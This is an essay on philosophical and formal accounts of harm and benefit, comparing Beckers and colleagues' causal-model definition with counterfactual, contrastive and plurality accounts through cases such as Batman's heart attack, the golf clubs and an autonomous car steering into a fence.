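Theorists of causation had already met this problem. David Lewis used preemption to argue that one event can cause another that doesn't depend on it, and according to Beckers and colleagues everyone now accepts this. Their account of harm uses a definition of actual cause that can handle such cases, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which Joseph Halpern published in 2015. They put it in a contrastive form, where $X = x$ rather than $X = x'$ causes $\varphi$ rather than $\varphi'$. $X$ can be one variable or several, and there are three conditions:

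- AC1. $(\mathcal{M}, u) \models X = x \wedge \varphi$.
- AC2. There is a set of variables $W$, with actual values $w$, such that $(\mathcal{M}, u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\varphi'$, where $\varphi'$ rules out $\varphi$.
- AC3. No smaller part of $X$ meets these conditions by itself.

AC1 requires that the cause and the effect both happened. AC2 is the but-for test, except that while we change $X$, we may hold some other variables at their actual values. If we hold none, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. AC3 requires that the cause include no unnecessary parts. If a blackbird was singing when Batman had his heart attack, the heart attack and the singing together would pass AC1 and AC2, but they would fail AC3 because the singing is unnecessary.

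To apply this to Batman, let $H$ be 1 if he has a heart attack and $C$ be 1 if the cannonball hits him. Beckers and colleagues add two variables for the route his death takes. $S$ is 1 if he dies of the heart attack, and $K$ is 1 if the cannonball kills him, which it can do only if he is still alive. $D$ is 1 if he dies. Then

$$S = H, \qquad K = \min(1 - S,\, C), \qquad D = \max(S, K).$$

In the actual context $H = C = 1$.

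| Intervention | $S$ | $K$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $H \leftarrow 0$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $H \leftarrow 0$, holding $K$ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row applies the but-for test, and Batman dies. In the third row we hold $K$ at its actual value, which is that the cannonball did not kill him, and he lives. The heart attack therefore passes AC2 and is an actual cause of his death. The third row describes a cannonball that hits a living man and fails to kill him. It is meant only to isolate the difference the heart attack made through its own causal path, not to show what would have happened.

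The cannonball fails the same test. If we set $C$ to 0, Batman still has his heart attack, so $S = 1$ and $D = 1$ no matter which other variables we hold at their actual values.

The result is different for overdetermination. For the two gunmen, $D = \max(X, Y)$ with $X = Y = 1$, the same equation as for the dry forest. If we set $X$ to 0, Z still dies because $Y$ is still 1, and holding $Y$ at its actual value changes nothing. Z survives only if we set both to 0. Under the definition, the actual cause is therefore the pair of shots, and each shot is part of a cause. This may disappoint anyone who thinks each gunman killed Z. Beckers and colleagues say that most of their analysis would carry over to other definitions of actual cause, so anyone with that view could look for one on which each shot is a cause by itself.

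### From causes to harms

With $U(o)$ for the utility of outcome $o$ and $d$ for the default utility, Beckers and colleagues define harm as follows. $X = x$ harms a person if, for the actual outcome $o$ and some alternative $x'$,

- H1. $U(o) < d$; and
- H2. for some better outcome $o'$, with $U(o') > U(o)$, conditions AC1 to AC3 are met when the cause is $X = x$ (in contrast to $x'$) and the effect is $O = o$ (in contrast to $o'$).

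It strictly harms the person if, in addition,

- H3. $U(o) \leq U(o'')$, where $o''$ is the outcome of setting $X$ to $x'$ and holding nothing else fixed.

Suppose Batman's utility is 1 if he is alive and 0 if he is dead, and the default is 1. His actual utility of 0 is below the default, so H1 holds. The heart attack causes him to be dead rather than alive, which is worse for him, so H2 holds. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him and his utility would still have been 0. Since $0 \leq 0$, H3 holds. All three conditions are met, so the heart attack strictly harms him.

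In the choking case, H2 is satisfied without holding anything fixed. We can give Knight's action three values (leave Phil alone, choke him, dismember him), and H2 requires only that some alternative give Phil a better outcome, as leaving him alone does. Beckers and colleagues make this point about a similar case, in which the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He would otherwise have sprayed both, but he could have left Batman alone. Their formal version of the counterfactual account also compares the act with "some alternative", so it counts the Joker's act as a harm. The philosophers' version compares the act only with what would have happened instead.

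Without H1, letting any alternative count would classify far too many actions as harmful. You could almost always do something that would make a stranger better off, so you would be harming that stranger by doing anything else. The default utility in H1 prevents this, because a stranger who is already at the default is not harmed by missing out on your help.

Without H2, an act would harm someone whenever it caused an outcome below the default, even if the default was out of reach. Surgery for some diseases can bring only temporary relief, and if the default for a patient is to be alive and healthy, a successful operation would count as harming her. In another case, which Beckers and colleagues take from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, Barney has a painful disease and two pills, A for Monday and B for Tuesday. Both together would cure him completely ($O = 2$), A alone gives a partial cure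 ($O = 1$), and without A nothing helps ($O = 0$). Barney is misinformed about the pills. He takes A and skips B, and would have taken B only if he had skipped A. Taking A caused him to end up at 1, below a default of 2. But if we set $A$ to 0, he ends up at 0, which is worse, so under H2 taking A didn't harm him. Skipping B did harm him, since taking both pills would have cured him.

The default need not result from any particular action, whereas Richens and colleagues compare an act with a default action. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard, very reliable medicine, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that leaves her far worse off than her illness had. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed her. But if prescribing the standard medicine is the default action, we compare his act with itself and find no harm. Richens and colleagues can choose a different default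 action for this question, but Beckers and colleagues object that the account has no systematic rule for choosing one.

There is no systematic rule for choosing a default utility either. Beckers and colleagues imagine an automated system that classifies brain scans more accurately than people do but misses one patient's operable tumour, which a human reader would probably have caught. The patient dies, and his family says he was harmed. The hospital answers that using the system was the best policy, so his death should be compared only with outcomes that were possible under that policy. On this definition, the family and the hospital disagree about the default, and H1 to H3 do not specify which default to use.

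### A car, a fence and a third option

Harm and strict harm differ in a case with three outcomes. An autonomous car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead. It could alert Bob, the driver, but the manufacturer's standard allows a driver 10 seconds to react, and the crash is only 8 seconds away. The software steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob much less severely than hitting the stationary car would have. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car.

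The manufacturer has given the software two options in such situations, to drive into the fence ($F = 1$) or not to intervene ($F = 0$). Let $V$ be 1 if there is a stationary car in the way, and let $FH$ and $CH$ record whether Bob's car hits the fence or the other car. Then

$$F = V, \qquad FH = F, \qquad CH = \min(V,\, 1 - FH).$$

| Intervention | $FH$ | $CH$ | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
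| None | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $F \leftarrow 0$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $F \leftarrow 0$, holding $CH$ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a default of 1, H1 holds because 0.5 is below it. H2 holds because of the last row, where hitting the fence makes the difference between a mild injury and none. H3 fails because, if the software had not intervened and we hold nothing else fixed, Bob would have been at 0, which is worse than 0.5. So steering into the fence harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him.

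The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and argue that it was justified. Whenever an act harms someone without strictly harming them, the alternative would have strictly harmed them. Here, not intervening would have left Bob at 0, whereas the fence would have left him at 0.5.

Bob disagrees. He says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back unhurt. In his model the software has a third option, $F = 2$, which alerts him and leaves him at 1. Compared with that option, H3 is satisfied, since $0.5 \leq 1$, and steering into the fence strictly harmed him.

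Adding the option to alert Bob changes the verdict only if Bob is right about his driving. If he would have taken the full 10 seconds, alerting him would have ended in the same collision as doing nothing. The alternative then leaves him at 0, so H3 fails again and there is harm but not strict harm.

The same structure applies when a bystander saves your life by pushing you out of the path of a car, skinning your knee. If we hold fixed that the car doesn't hit you, the push makes you worse off, so it harms you if the default is an uninjured life. It doesn't strictly harm you, because the car would have hit you without it. Beckers and colleagues report that Carlson, Johansson and Risberg see no harm at all in a case much like Bob's. Of the two notions, only strict harm matches their judgement.

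The two notions rarely give different results. They do so only when the cause isn't a but-for cause of the better outcome, there are at least three possible outcomes, and the actual outcome lies between the one we reach by holding things fixed and the one that would really have followed.

### Contrasts

H2 formalizes a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Bontly. On his account, an event harms someone if the event, rather than some contrasting event, causes one state of affairs rather than another, and the person is worse off in the state that came about. Beckers and colleagues add the default and a formal definition of causation, which Bontly's account lacks.

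In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott (2015) defends a similar definition but interprets "causes" counterfactually. An event $c$ rather than $c^*$ harms you if $c^*$ would have led to a better result for you. Whether an event harms you therefore depends on what it is compared with. Sipping hemlock harmed Socrates compared with sipping wine, but not compared with guzzling hemlock. Similarly, choking Phil harms him compared with leaving him alone, but not compared with dismembering him.

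Contrasts can also explain why some cases seem unclear. An assassin's captain yells "fire!", his assistant shoots, and the victim, who has heard the yell, ducks and survives. Whether the yell benefited her depends on what we compare it with, and Northcott fills in the story in two ways. In one, the alternative was silence, so without the yell there would have been no shot, and a surge in the crowd was about to carry her to safety. She would have lived anyway, so the yell did nothing for her. In the other, the captain was about to give a silent signal instead, which would have killed her, so his impulsive yell saved her life.

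This doesn't solve the Batman case. Batman dies with or without the heart attack, so on Northcott's reading the heart attack does not harm him. Northcott concedes that counterfactual theories still have trouble with preemption, but he thinks it is premature to reject them for that reason.

One of Johansson and Risberg's two complaints about contrastive accounts concerns what may count as an effect. Suppose Batman gives Robin one very good golf club but could have given him two excellent ones or none. Giving him one club rather than none causes Robin to own an odd number of clubs rather than an even number (zero is even). If the nearest world in which he owns an even number is the one with two excellent clubs, he would have been better off there, so contrastive accounts imply that the gift harmed him, which is absurd. Beckers and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare the whole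 outcomes of interventions. Setting the gift to "none" leaves Robin with no clubs, which isn't better for him than having one.

Their other objection is that harm seems to matter morally, and it is hard to see how it could if the same act harms someone relative to one contrast but not another, since a person either performs an act or doesn't. They add that "harms" doesn't behave like "tall", whose truth shifts with the comparison, because a mosquito bite is still harmful in a conversation about deaths. Northcott would answer that once we have fixed the contrasts, whether someone suffered harm is as objective as any counterfactual. That leaves open who fixes them. Knight, for example, would presumably choose to be compared with the man who dismembers people.

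### Events that harm together

Neil Feit keeps the counterfactual account and extends it. Several events can harm a person together although none of them does so alone, much as pearls can form a circle although no single pearl does. In the simplest version of the idea, which Carlson and colleagues call the minimal plurality account, a group of events harms a person if and only if

1. she would have been better off if none of them had occurred; and
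2. no smaller group within it is such that she would have been better off if none of *its* events had occurred.

The two shots therefore harm Z together. A blackbird's song can't be counted with them, because the shots meet Condition 1 without it. Condition 2 excludes unnecessary events, as AC3 does, so the minimal plurality account and the formal definition agree about the two gunmen.

The two accounts give different results for Batman. On the minimal plurality account, the heart attack and the cannonball harm him together, but the heart attack alone does not. Carlson and colleagues object with a case in which X shoots Z dead and Y's bullet then hits the body. Y would have killed Z if X hadn't, so on that account the two shots form a harmful group. Yet Y's bullet did nothing to make Z worse off, so belonging to a harmful group is a poor substitute for doing harm. Under the formal definition,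 X's shot does all of the harm.

The choking case is harder still for Feit, because the dismemberment never happened and so can't belong to a group of actual events. He puts Knight's feelings of rage in the group instead. But if Knight would have left Phil alone had he felt no rage, the rage meets both conditions by itself, and the choking is no longer part of the harmful group.

The account also misses what looks like a model case of joint harm. X and Y each inject Z with a substance that is harmless alone, and the mixture kills him. He would have lived if either injection had been left out, so each one harms him, and condition 2 therefore implies that the pair does not. The formal definition has the same gap, since with $D = \min(X, Y)$ each injection passes AC2 alone and the pair fails AC3. The gap matters less for the formal definition, because Beckers and colleagues never offered group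 harm as a replacement for the harm done by single events.

| Case | Counterfactual account | Minimal plurality account | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, then cannonball | neither harms | the two together harm | the heart attack harms |
| Knight chokes Phil | no harm | the choking doesn't harm | the choking harms |
| Two simultaneous fatal shots | neither harms | the two together harm | the two together harm |
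| Two injections, deadly only when mixed | each harms | each harms, but not the pair | each harms, but not the pair |

Feit counts some groups as harmful that the minimal plurality account excludes. Suppose three people shoot Z, and any two shots would have been fatal but no single shot would have injured him. On the minimal plurality account, each pair of shots harms Z, but all three together do not. Feit wants to include all three, so he also counts any group made up of harmful minimal groups.

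Carlson and colleagues show that Feit's view leads to a contradiction. Z has a terrible headache and takes two painkillers, although one would have been enough and two give him heartburn. If he had skipped either pill, he would still have taken the other. His well-being is 0 with no pills, 10 with one and 8 with both. Without pill A he would have been at 10, so A harms him by 2, and so does B. On Feit's view the pair therefore harms him. If benefit mirrors harm, the pair also benefits him, since he would have been at 0 without it and removing just one pill would not have made him worse off. So the same two events are both harmful and beneficial overall, which Carlson and colleagues take to be conceptually impossible.

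Feit's more precise version, which assigns degrees of harm, has the same problem. Two events that harm someone to the same degree still form a harmful pair, so the painkillers still form one. Events that harm her to degrees 5 and 10 may not, if she would have been no better off had neither happened. It seems arbitrary for the result to depend on whether the degrees are equal. Magnus Jedenheim Edling's revision of the account gives the same contradictory result for the painkillers.

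A referee suggested also requiring that the person would have been better off without the whole group. With this requirement, the painkillers no longer harm Z together, but it fails in another case. Three people each inject a snakebite victim with an antidote that cures in one dose and kills in two or more. Without any injections the bite would have killed him, so on the amended view the three injections together don't harm him, although each pair does. Feit insists that all three shots harm Z together, so he can hardly accept this result for the three injections.

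### Negative influence

Johansson and Risberg take this kind of problem as a sign that harm should not be defined in terms of counterfactuals. A stock market crash can damage an economy even if some other event would otherwise have damaged it just as badly. On their account, the same is true of people, because to harm someone is to adversely affect her well-being. Choking Phil adversely affected his well-being, so it harmed him, whatever Knight would have done instead.

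The counterfactual account also counts some harmless things as harms. In one example, Robin is in pain, and an essentially omniscient being believes that he is. If the being had lacked the belief, Robin would not have been in pain, so the account implies that the belief harms him. A causal model avoids this by treating the pain as a cause of the belief, so that intervening on the belief does not change the pain. However, if the being cannot be wrong, that intervention is impossible.

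Johansson and Risberg also argue that the counterfactual account leads to bad advice. Batman has four buttons, and we can suppose they would leave him at 10, 9, 2 and 1. If he didn't press the second he would press the first, and if he didn't press the third he would press the fourth. On the counterfactual account, the second button therefore harms him by 1 and the third benefits him by 1. If we have some reason to prefer an act that doesn't harm us to one that does, he has a reason to press the third button rather than the second, which would leave him at 2 instead of 9. The formal definition avoids this because it compares each button with all the others.

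It does less well with another of their cases, in which fans of Batman stand in line to cure his illness and only one will get to give him a pill. Their version has a hundred fans, but three are enough. Untreated, Batman would be at 0.2. The first two fans have pills that would raise him to 0.8, and the third has one that also tastes of strawberries and would raise him to 0.9. The first fan gives him her pill. If she hadn't, the second would have, and the third would have given him hers only if both of the others had failed to. The first fan could not have raised Batman above 0.8, but she plainly benefited him.

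If the first fan's act is set to 0 and the second fan's is held at its actual value, which is also 0, the third fan steps in and Batman reaches 0.9. The first fan's pill therefore causes him to be at 0.8 rather than 0.9, so H2 holds. If the first fan's act is set to 0 and nothing is held fixed, the second fan leaves him at 0.8, and $0.8 \leq 0.8$, so H3 holds. H1 holds only if the default is above 0.8, in which case the first fan has strictly harmed Batman by curing him.

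Johansson and Risberg's account avoids this trouble, but only because it leaves the judgement to the reader. They deny that it is circular, arguing that "negatively affects" and "harms" differ in meaning because an ill-advised revision can negatively affect a poem, but nobody can harm a poem. They also see it as an advantage that unclear cases stay unclear under their account. If anything you do in a conversation, including saying nothing, will annoy the other person equally, it is hard to say whether your silence harms him, and just as hard to say whether it negatively affects him. They suspect that what makes an influence negative varies, and that it is sometimes a causal fact, sometimes a counterfactual one and sometimes something else.

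In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Aaron Thieme (2024) tries instead to repair the counterfactual account. He traces its failures with preemption, overdetermination and choice to a single mistake, evaluating every act by the same criterion. He argues that situations raise prudential questions and that only some acts, the relevant alternatives, bear directly on them. His revised account gives those alternatives priority. This is close to contrastivism, except that the comparison comes from the question the situation raises. How much it improves on contrastivism depends on how firmly a situation settles which question it raises.

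In a later paper, *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, Thieme (2025) is more critical of counterfactual accounts. He argues that philosophers have overlooked what these cases show, which is that grounding, where one fact holds in virtue of another, matters for harm and benefit. Johansson and Risberg used grounding against causal accounts in their C-fibers case, whereas Thieme challenges the counterfactual account and claims that no version of that account adequately meets the challenge.

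The formal definition may already rely on something like grounding. In the Batman model, $S$ stands for dying of a heart attack and $D$ for dying, and the equation $D = \max(S, K)$ connects them. Dying of a heart attack is a way of dying, not a cause of it. A structural equation can represent either kind of dependence, but the model doesn't distinguish between them, so calling the result "actual causation" uses the word "causation" more broadly than usual.

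### How much depends on the modeller

The verdict on Batman depends on including $S$ and $K$. Without them, the equation for his death is $D = \max(H, C)$, the same as for the two simultaneous shots. The heart attack alone is then no longer an actual cause, and only the heart attack and the cannonball together harm him. Beckers and colleagues have good reason to include the extra variables, because Batman was already dead when the cannonball arrived. Variables that record when he is alive would also capture this asymmetry, but the modeller has to notice it and include it.

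In a harder example, which Beckers and colleagues compare to Sophie's choice, an agent must choose which of two children will live. Both outcomes are equally bad for her, and the default is that both children live. She saves the first child. If we hold fixed that the first child lives and switch her choice, both children live, so her choice strictly harmed her. On the counterfactual account it did not, because the other choice would have been just as bad. Beckers and colleagues present this as a difference between the two accounts, not as an objection to theirs. But the result requires a separate variable for each child, so that we can hold one fixed while the other changes. This fits poorly with their policy of putting everything that matters into one outcome variable so that nobody can intervene on its parts. If that variable covers both children, her choice leads directly to one of two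 equally bad outcomes and harms nobody by her scale of utility.

Whether an act counts as harm also depends on which values a variable can take. In one of Shiffrin's cases, Betty is drowning and Veronica pulls her out by the arm, breaking it. If the model's only options are this rescue and no rescue, being saved is the best available outcome and the rescue did not harm Betty. If the model also includes a rescue that leaves the arm intact, the answer depends on the default. Veronica harmed Betty if the default is "saved and uninjured", but not if it is "drowned". Beckers and colleagues find "drowned" a quite defensible default, since getting out alive is presumably all that mattered to Betty at the time.

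Beckers and colleagues accept all of this. They don't expect there to be a single correct model, and they regard the flexibility of the default as a feature. On their account, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life have different defaults in mind. This is a fair reply where the disputed part of the model can be investigated, as engineers could investigate whether the software could have alerted Bob and how fast he reacts. It is weaker for defaults. They point to existing work on how to choose variables, but as far as they know nobody has discussed how to choose a default utility. Two people who agree on every fact about Betty's rescue can still set different defaults, and the definition identifies that disagreement without resolving it.

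Some disagreements remain even when everyone writes down the same equations. Northcott gives several preemption cases that he thinks have the same structure, though people judge them differently. In one, a criminal hires thugs to break a shopkeeper's legs before a burglary, but when they arrive a loan shark is already doing it. People say the loan shark harms the shopkeeper. In another, you return an unused drinks coupon to a hotel's reception, and the receptionist gives it to a new guest, whose free drink makes him ill. If you hadn't returned it, she would have given him one of her many other coupons. People say you didn't harm the guest.

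Under the formal definition, your returning the coupon strictly harmed the guest, just as the heart attack strictly harmed Batman. If we set your returning it to 0 and hold fixed that the receptionist hands over no other coupon, the guest gets no free drink and stays well. Adjusting the default doesn't change this result, because being well is as reasonable a default for the guest as walking is for the shopkeeper. Northcott suspects that our judgements about such cases are unstable and depend on how the story is told. If so, a theory might explain some of them away.

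Beckers and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example in which an officer must decide whether to order two soldiers to shoot a man. One soldier is loyal and will obey, and the other is an enemy spy who will do the opposite, so the man dies either way. If the officer gives the order, the loyal soldier shoots. Holding fixed that the spy doesn't shoot, the man would have lived without the order, so the order caused his death. If the officer stays silent, the spy shoots. Holding fixed that the loyal soldier doesn't shoot, the man would have lived if the officer had given the order, so the silence caused his death too. Beckers and colleagues find the verdict on the order unproblematic and the verdict on the silence far less plausible. One could separate the two by adding a norm to the model that treats giving an order to shoot as abnormal and staying silent as normal. They set the difficulty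 aside because it belongs to causation in general, and as H1 to H3 stand, the officer strictly harms the man whether or not he gives the order.

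## Benefit, and the difference between harming and failing to benefit

Most writers define benefit by reversing their definition of harm. On the counterfactual account, as stated in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson, 2018), an event benefits a person if and only if she would have been worse off without it. Let $W(e)$ be her well-being in the nearest world where the event $e$ occurs, and let $W(\neg e)$ be her well-being in whichever world without $e$ is nearest to that one. Then $e$ harms her if $W(e) < W(\neg e)$ and benefits her if $W(e) > W(\neg e)$.

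The words "nearest to that one" matter for events that never happen, such as your escape from a North Korean labour camp. You aren't in a camp, so the escape would probably look harmful if we compared it with your actual life. Carlson instead compares it with staying in the camp.

A symmetric definition of harm and benefit also has the same kinds of problems for both. Suppose someone invites you to a party and you enjoy it, but without the invitation you would have gone to a concert and enjoyed that more. On the counterfactual account, the invitation harmed you.

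Beckers and colleagues doubt that benefit is always the mirror image of harm, and treating it that way wouldn't suit their own definition of harm. If we reverse condition H1, an act benefits someone only if she ends up above the default utility. Barney's pill would then not have benefited him, because it raised him from 0 to 1 and his default was 2. In the heart attack case, Batman's default was 1, the top of the scale, so nothing could benefit him. Even a doctor who restarted his heart would only return him to the default.

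### Why harms might matter more

Shiffrin claims that averting harm matters more than providing a comparable benefit, which is a moral objection to this symmetry. She concedes that "comparable" is obscure, but thinks rough comparisons, such as minor harms with minor benefits, are enough. She also does not think preventing harm always comes first. For example, personal relationships can permit you to pursue a benefit for someone even when you could prevent harm elsewhere.

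Suppose two patients are unconscious and nobody knows their wishes. One will sink to −20 without surgery and end up at −5 with it. The other is healthy at 40, and surgery would take her to 55 by giving her an exceptional memory. Each operation leaves the same painful wound. On the symmetric definition, each patient gains 15 overall and suffers the same *pro tanto* harm. Shiffrin thinks the surgeon may operate to avert the greater harm, but not to provide the pure benefit. Even if the healthy patient were glad of her new memory, she could demand compensation for the wound, which the other patient could not reasonably do.

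A defender of the symmetric definition could reply that 15 points matter more to someone at −20 than to someone at 40. This might explain why the surgeon may operate on only one of them. It explains the healthy patient's claim to compensation less well, because she gained more than she lost from the wound. Shiffrin also describes a weaker form of the asymmetry, in which a surgeon may harm someone to benefit her but needs a stronger justification. For instance, he might have to act from a good motive and accept liability for the wound.

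Shiffrin's view isn't simply that falls matter more than rises. Suppose the patient already has the exceptional memory and will drop from 55 to 40 unless the surgeon operates. Losing it would leave her worse off than before, so the loss is a harm on the earlier-state view. Shiffrin thinks operating without evidence of the patient's will would still be wrong, unless the patient identifies with her memory so strongly that losing it would be a harm.

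This exception fits the alternative conception of harm that Shiffrin sketches, which is based on the will. Roughly, a condition harms a person if it conflicts strongly with what she would rationally will for herself, as pain and disability usually do. An ordinary memory doesn't conflict with anyone's will like this, even if a better one would be welcome. On this view, harm and benefit are different kinds of condition rather than opposite directions on one scale. This would explain why harm has priority, but it doesn't provide a common measure for comparing a harm with a benefit.

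Shiffrin also doesn't distinguish harming from failing to benefit by whether someone acts. If someone could easily relieve your suffering and doesn't, she thinks it is plausible to say that he harms you, even though he leaves you no worse off than before. Some failures to help may therefore be harms, and a definition has to separate them from the failures that aren't.

### Golf clubs and tips

The standard test case comes from Ben Bradley. Batman has some golf clubs that he was going to give to Robin, but he decides to keep them. If he hadn't decided to keep them, Robin would have got them and been better off. Let $G$ be 1 if Batman gives Robin the clubs and 0 if he keeps them, and let $O$ be 1 if Robin has them. Then

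$$O = G.$$

Suppose Robin's utility is 0.7 with the clubs and 0.6 without them, and Batman keeps them. An intervention that sets $G$ to 1, so that Batman gives Robin the clubs, would raise Robin's utility from 0.6 to 0.7. On the counterfactual account, Batman therefore harms Robin by keeping the clubs, though most people would say that he merely failed to benefit him.

Beckers and colleagues' condition H2 also holds, because keeping the clubs causes Robin's utility to be 0.6 rather than 0.7. But nothing in the story suggests that Robin is entitled to expect golf clubs, so they set the default at 0.6. His utility is not below that, so H1 fails and he suffers no harm. Now suppose that Batman is a professional golfer, that Robin has been his caddy for years, and that Batman has bought him a set of clubs at the start of every season. Then 0.7 is a plausible default, and keeping the clubs harms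 Robin.

They then replace the clubs with a tip. Batman thinks about tipping his waiter but keeps the money, and if he hadn't decided to keep it, the waiter would have got it. The equation is the same, and we can use the same utilities.

| Case | Actual utility | Utility if $G = 1$ | Default | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clubs, with no reason to expect them | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | no |
| Clubs, for a caddy who gets a set every year | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | yes |
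| Tip, in a European country where nobody expects one | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | no |
| Tip, in the United States | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | yes |

The default is the only number that differs between these cases, so it alone makes the difference between harming and failing to benefit. Beckers and colleagues, who note that Richens and colleagues make the same point about such examples, give different kinds of reasons for the two defaults. For Robin they ask what he is entitled to expect, while for the waiter they point out that he almost always gets a tip and depends on tips for much of his income. Suppose a manager has always pocketed his waiters' tips. The waiters have learned to expect nothing, but they are entitled to the money. The manager harms them only if entitlement, rather than expectation, sets the default, but entitlement looks like a moral judgement.

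The philosophers' version of the counterfactual account can avoid some of these verdicts without a default. In one of Klocksiem's cases, Clark has a $50 bill in his pocket, wonders whether to give it to Jimmy, and decides not to. If he hadn't made that decision, he might have kept dithering or forgotten about it, and Jimmy would have been no richer. So the decision need not have harmed Jimmy. This reasoning doesn't work for the formal version, which compares the act with any alternative, including handing over the money. It also doesn't work for the golf clubs case, where we are told that Batman would have given the clubs away.

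### Harm that nobody does

Justin Klocksiem accepts that Robin suffers harm when Batman keeps the clubs, but denies that Batman harms him. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) explain and reject his solution in *Doing Harm*. Klocksiem holds that an agent harms someone if and only if the agent is causally or morally responsible for a final harm to that person. A harm is final if its harmfulness doesn't come from a further harm it produces. Stubbing your toe is only an instrumental harm, because it is bad for you through the pain it causes, which is a final harm.

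An agent is causally responsible only if he starts the causal chain that leads to the final harm, or contributes significantly to it. He is morally responsible only if he violates an obligation, either in causing the harm or in failing to prevent or reduce it. Klocksiem thinks Batman's role is passive, and on a natural reading of the story Batman has no obligation to give Robin the clubs, so he doesn't do harm to Robin. Not leaving a tip would presumably count as doing harm wherever customers have an obligation to leave one. Obligations would then play the same role for Klocksiem as the default does for Beckers and colleagues.

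Carlson and colleagues reply that critics mainly object to the claim that Batman's *decision* harms Robin, and Klocksiem still accepts that claim. He could say that people reject it only because they confuse it with the claim that Batman does harm. But Carlson and colleagues think neither claim can be true without the other. If someone performs a kick, he kicks, and "harm" should work the same way, so if Batman does something that is a harm to Robin, he does harm to Robin.

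They also ask what the final harm in the story could be. Klocksiem needs one other than Batman's decision, because Batman plainly contributes to that decision and so would be causally responsible for the harm and do harm after all. Robin's continued use of his old clubs doesn't seem to qualify, because if he had stopped using them, he would probably have used a third set or given up golf, and neither would have made him better off. A more promising candidate is a negative event, such as Robin's *not* being happy to degree 10. But if there are events like that, people suffer harm every time they miss out on a benefit, and even when they receive one, since Jimmy could get $50 and still suffer the event of not getting $1,000.

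In another case, Batman has two sets of clubs, one very good and one superb. Robin would be at 8 with the very good set, at 10 with the superb set and at 0 with neither. Batman gives him the very good set, but would otherwise have given him the superb one. On the counterfactual account, the gift harms Robin by 2. Batman actively causes Robin to own the very good set, and Robin would have been better off otherwise, so owning it seems to be a final harm for which Batman is causally responsible. Klocksiem's view then implies that Batman does harm to Robin by raising him to 8, but would not have done harm by leaving him at 0. This objection is stronger than the one about the word "harm" because it doesn't depend on how English nouns and verbs work.

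### Harms that leave people better off than benefits

The four buttons that would leave Batman at 10, 9, 2 and 1 raised a similar problem, since on the counterfactual account the second harms him and the third benefits him. In *Benefits are Better than Harms*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg defend a general condition that these verdicts violate. If one option would leave a person much better off than another, the better option would harm her only if the worse one would too, and the worse option would benefit her only if the better one would too.

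Their main example is Beth, who can visit one of three resorts or voluntarily go to prison for life. She would go to the terrible resort only if she had lost her preference for pleasant experiences, in which case she might just as well go to prison. With numbers added, the case looks like this:

| Option | Beth's well-being | What she would otherwise do | Verdict of the counterfactual account |
|---|---|---|---|
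| Moderately nice resort | 60 | Fantastic resort (90) | harm of 30 |
| Terrible resort | 30 | Prison (0) | benefit of 30 |

The moderately nice resort leaves her 30 points better off than the terrible one, but it counts as the harm.

Feit (2022) defends the counterfactual account in *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits*. According to his critics, he objects that the example changes the past, since Beth's preferences would have had to differ before she acted. We normally keep the past as it was when we ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Carlson and colleagues answer that if we are that strict, choosing most of the options people turn down would have been irrational and inexplicable. If we also keep people's intentions and decisions fixed, most of those alternatives would have been mere mistakes.

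Carlson's earlier article has a similar case that doesn't involve a change of preferences. You can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, and hitting a thin ring around it wins $1,200. Hitting board 2 wins $100, and missing everything wins nothing. You can hit either board at will, but not the ring. If you hit board 1, the nearest alternative is hitting the ring, so hitting the board harms you by $200. If you hit board 2, the nearest alternative is missing, so hitting the board benefits you by $100. As with the buttons, these results would give you a reason to aim for $100 rather than $1,000, and Carlson can't think of any reason to do that.

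One might object that a dart that missed board 1 could just as easily have also missed the ring. In that case, hitting board 1 neither harms nor benefits you. But hitting board 2 still benefits you, so the account still gives you a reason to prefer it.

Carlson also considers what he calls the Maximizing Account, which draws on a proposal by Melinda Roberts. An act harms someone if and only if the agent had an option that would have left her better off, and it benefits her if and only if there was no such option. This gives the right answers for the darts, because hitting the ring was never an option. Carlson objects that the account covers only actions. Suppose a machine picks one of two coins and tosses it. Tails on coin 1 wins you $1,000 and heads wins $2,000, while tails on coin 2 loses you $1,000 and heads loses $2,000. If we keep the counterfactual account for such events, tails harms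 you on coin 1, where you win $1,000, and benefits you on coin 2, where you lose $1,000.

The Maximizing Account also makes the problem of failing to benefit much worse. It implies that Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs, and that Clark harms Jimmy whatever Clark would otherwise have done. The default utility prevents this without bringing back the problem with the darts. In simple cases, where the act alone determines the outcome, it harms someone under H1 and H2 if and only if she ends up below the default and a better option was open. If an act meets both conditions, so does any alternative that would have left her even worse off. So if the default is high enough that giving Robin the very good clubs harms him, keeping both sets would harm him too. Beckers and colleagues' definition therefore satisfies the harm part of the condition. The benefit part depends on how benefit is defined,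 and reversing H1 doesn't give a good definition.

Feit relies more on his other answer, which uses his idea that events can harm or benefit a person together. He proposes a weaker condition that allows the better option to harm someone as long as the worse one would harm her or would be among some events that together harm her. A similar condition applies to benefits. Suppose Batman presses the second button, which leaves him at 9, and would otherwise have pressed the first because he likes the look of it. Pressing the second button harms him, but pressing it and liking the first button together benefit him, because if neither had happened he would have ended up at 2 or 1.

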